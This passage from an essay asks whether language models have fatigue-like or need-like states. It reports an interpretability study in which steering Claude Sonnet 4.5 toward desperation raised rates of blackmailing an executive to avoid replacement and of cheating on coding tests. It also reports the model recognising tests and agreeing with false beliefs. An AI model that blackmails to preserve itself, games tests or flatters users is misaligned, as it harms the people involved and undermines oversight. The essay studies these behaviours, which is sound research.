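The length of the conversation itself did not cause the failures either. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 when the model had its full history and by 0.50 when Mittal shortened the history. If long histories tired the model, shortening them should have helped. Shortening may have hurt because it removed the model's earlier working.

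Models do seem to get worse at answering questions about documents as the text gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that 26 models lost a median of 10.4 percentage points when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. But the models also had more text to search, which would make the task harder even for a well-rested person. Models also need no time to recover, because starting a new conversation removes the long text and any effect it had. Pasting the same text in again should bring the effect back, since the decline depends on the input, counting everything earlier in the conversation as input.

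An experimenter could test for something closer to fatigue by giving one copy of a model a long, frustrating task and another copy an equally long but easy one, then asking each copy the same unrelated questions later in its conversation. If the first copy did worse, the difficulty of the task would have had an effect beyond the length of the text.

### Desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

There is already evidence that one internal change can alter a model's behaviour in quite different situations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. After some further cleaning, the result was a direction for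 that emotion. They could then steer the model by replacing its internal state h with

h′ = h + s n v

where v is the direction scaled to length 1, n is the typical size of h, and s is the strength. A negative s pushes the model away from the emotion.

In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another test, it must write code that sums a list faster than any honest solution could, but it can cheat with a shortcut that works on the test cases and fails on other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive and how often it cheated, at a steering strength of 0.05.

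| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Away from desperation | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

On seven impossible coding tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered strongly away from desperation and about 70 per cent of the time when steered strongly towards it. The blackmail test used an earlier version of the model because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. Steering towards calm had the drawback of making the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

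The same direction affected both blackmail and cheating at code, though the two have little in common as inputs. A bodily state would make failures spread in the same way. Without steering, activity along the direction rose as the model kept failing the coding tests and fell after the shortcut passed. It also rose in a long programming session when the model's output mentioned having used 501,000 tokens and needing to be efficient, a situation roughly comparable to running low on energy.

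These states differ from fatigue in how long they last. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model's emotion directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. They looked for a signal that followed a character's mood throughout a conversation and didn't find a convincing one, though the model can still recover the mood from earlier text. Their steering made the state last artificially, so the experiment shows what a lasting state would do if the model had one.

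Sofroniew and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned these concepts largely from human writing, because predicting what a desperate character does next requires some representation of desperation. The model also accepts images, so text may not be the only source, but it has never had a body. Models may well have learned about hunger and fatigue in the same way, even though they mention internal states less often than people do when listing what a word brings to mind. What a model mentions is weak evidence of what it has learned, since Claude's written reasoning showed no sign of emotion when steering towards desperation made it cheat.

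So states learned from human writing can already shift behaviour across many tasks, which is one thing Kadambi and colleagues want from a body. But these states don't regulate anything. A thirsty person drinks and the thirst goes away, whereas Claude's desperation subsided when the code passed the tests, whether or not the code was good.

The results also complicate the idea that needs would make models safer. Calm restrained the model and desperation did the opposite. We might expect desperation in a system that must protect its own reserves and is about to lose them. In one of the steered blackmail attempts, the model's reasoning described threatening the executive as its only chance to survive. Man and colleagues recognised the problem in 2022, asking of robots built for self-preservation, "what could possibly go wrong?" They suggested giving such machines more feelings, so that they would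 have empathy for others. Nobody has shown that this would work in a language model.
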